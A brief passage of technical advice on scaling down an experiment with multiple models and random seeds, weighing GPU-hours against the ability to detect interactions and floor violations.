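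A developer with less compute should keep the four models, the separate category scores and the floors. Using three seeds per model reduces the main experiment to 12 runs, or about 107 GPU-hours, but would reveal only large interactions. With one seed, the developer can still reject a joint model that falls far below a floor, but cannot tell a modest interaction from chance.
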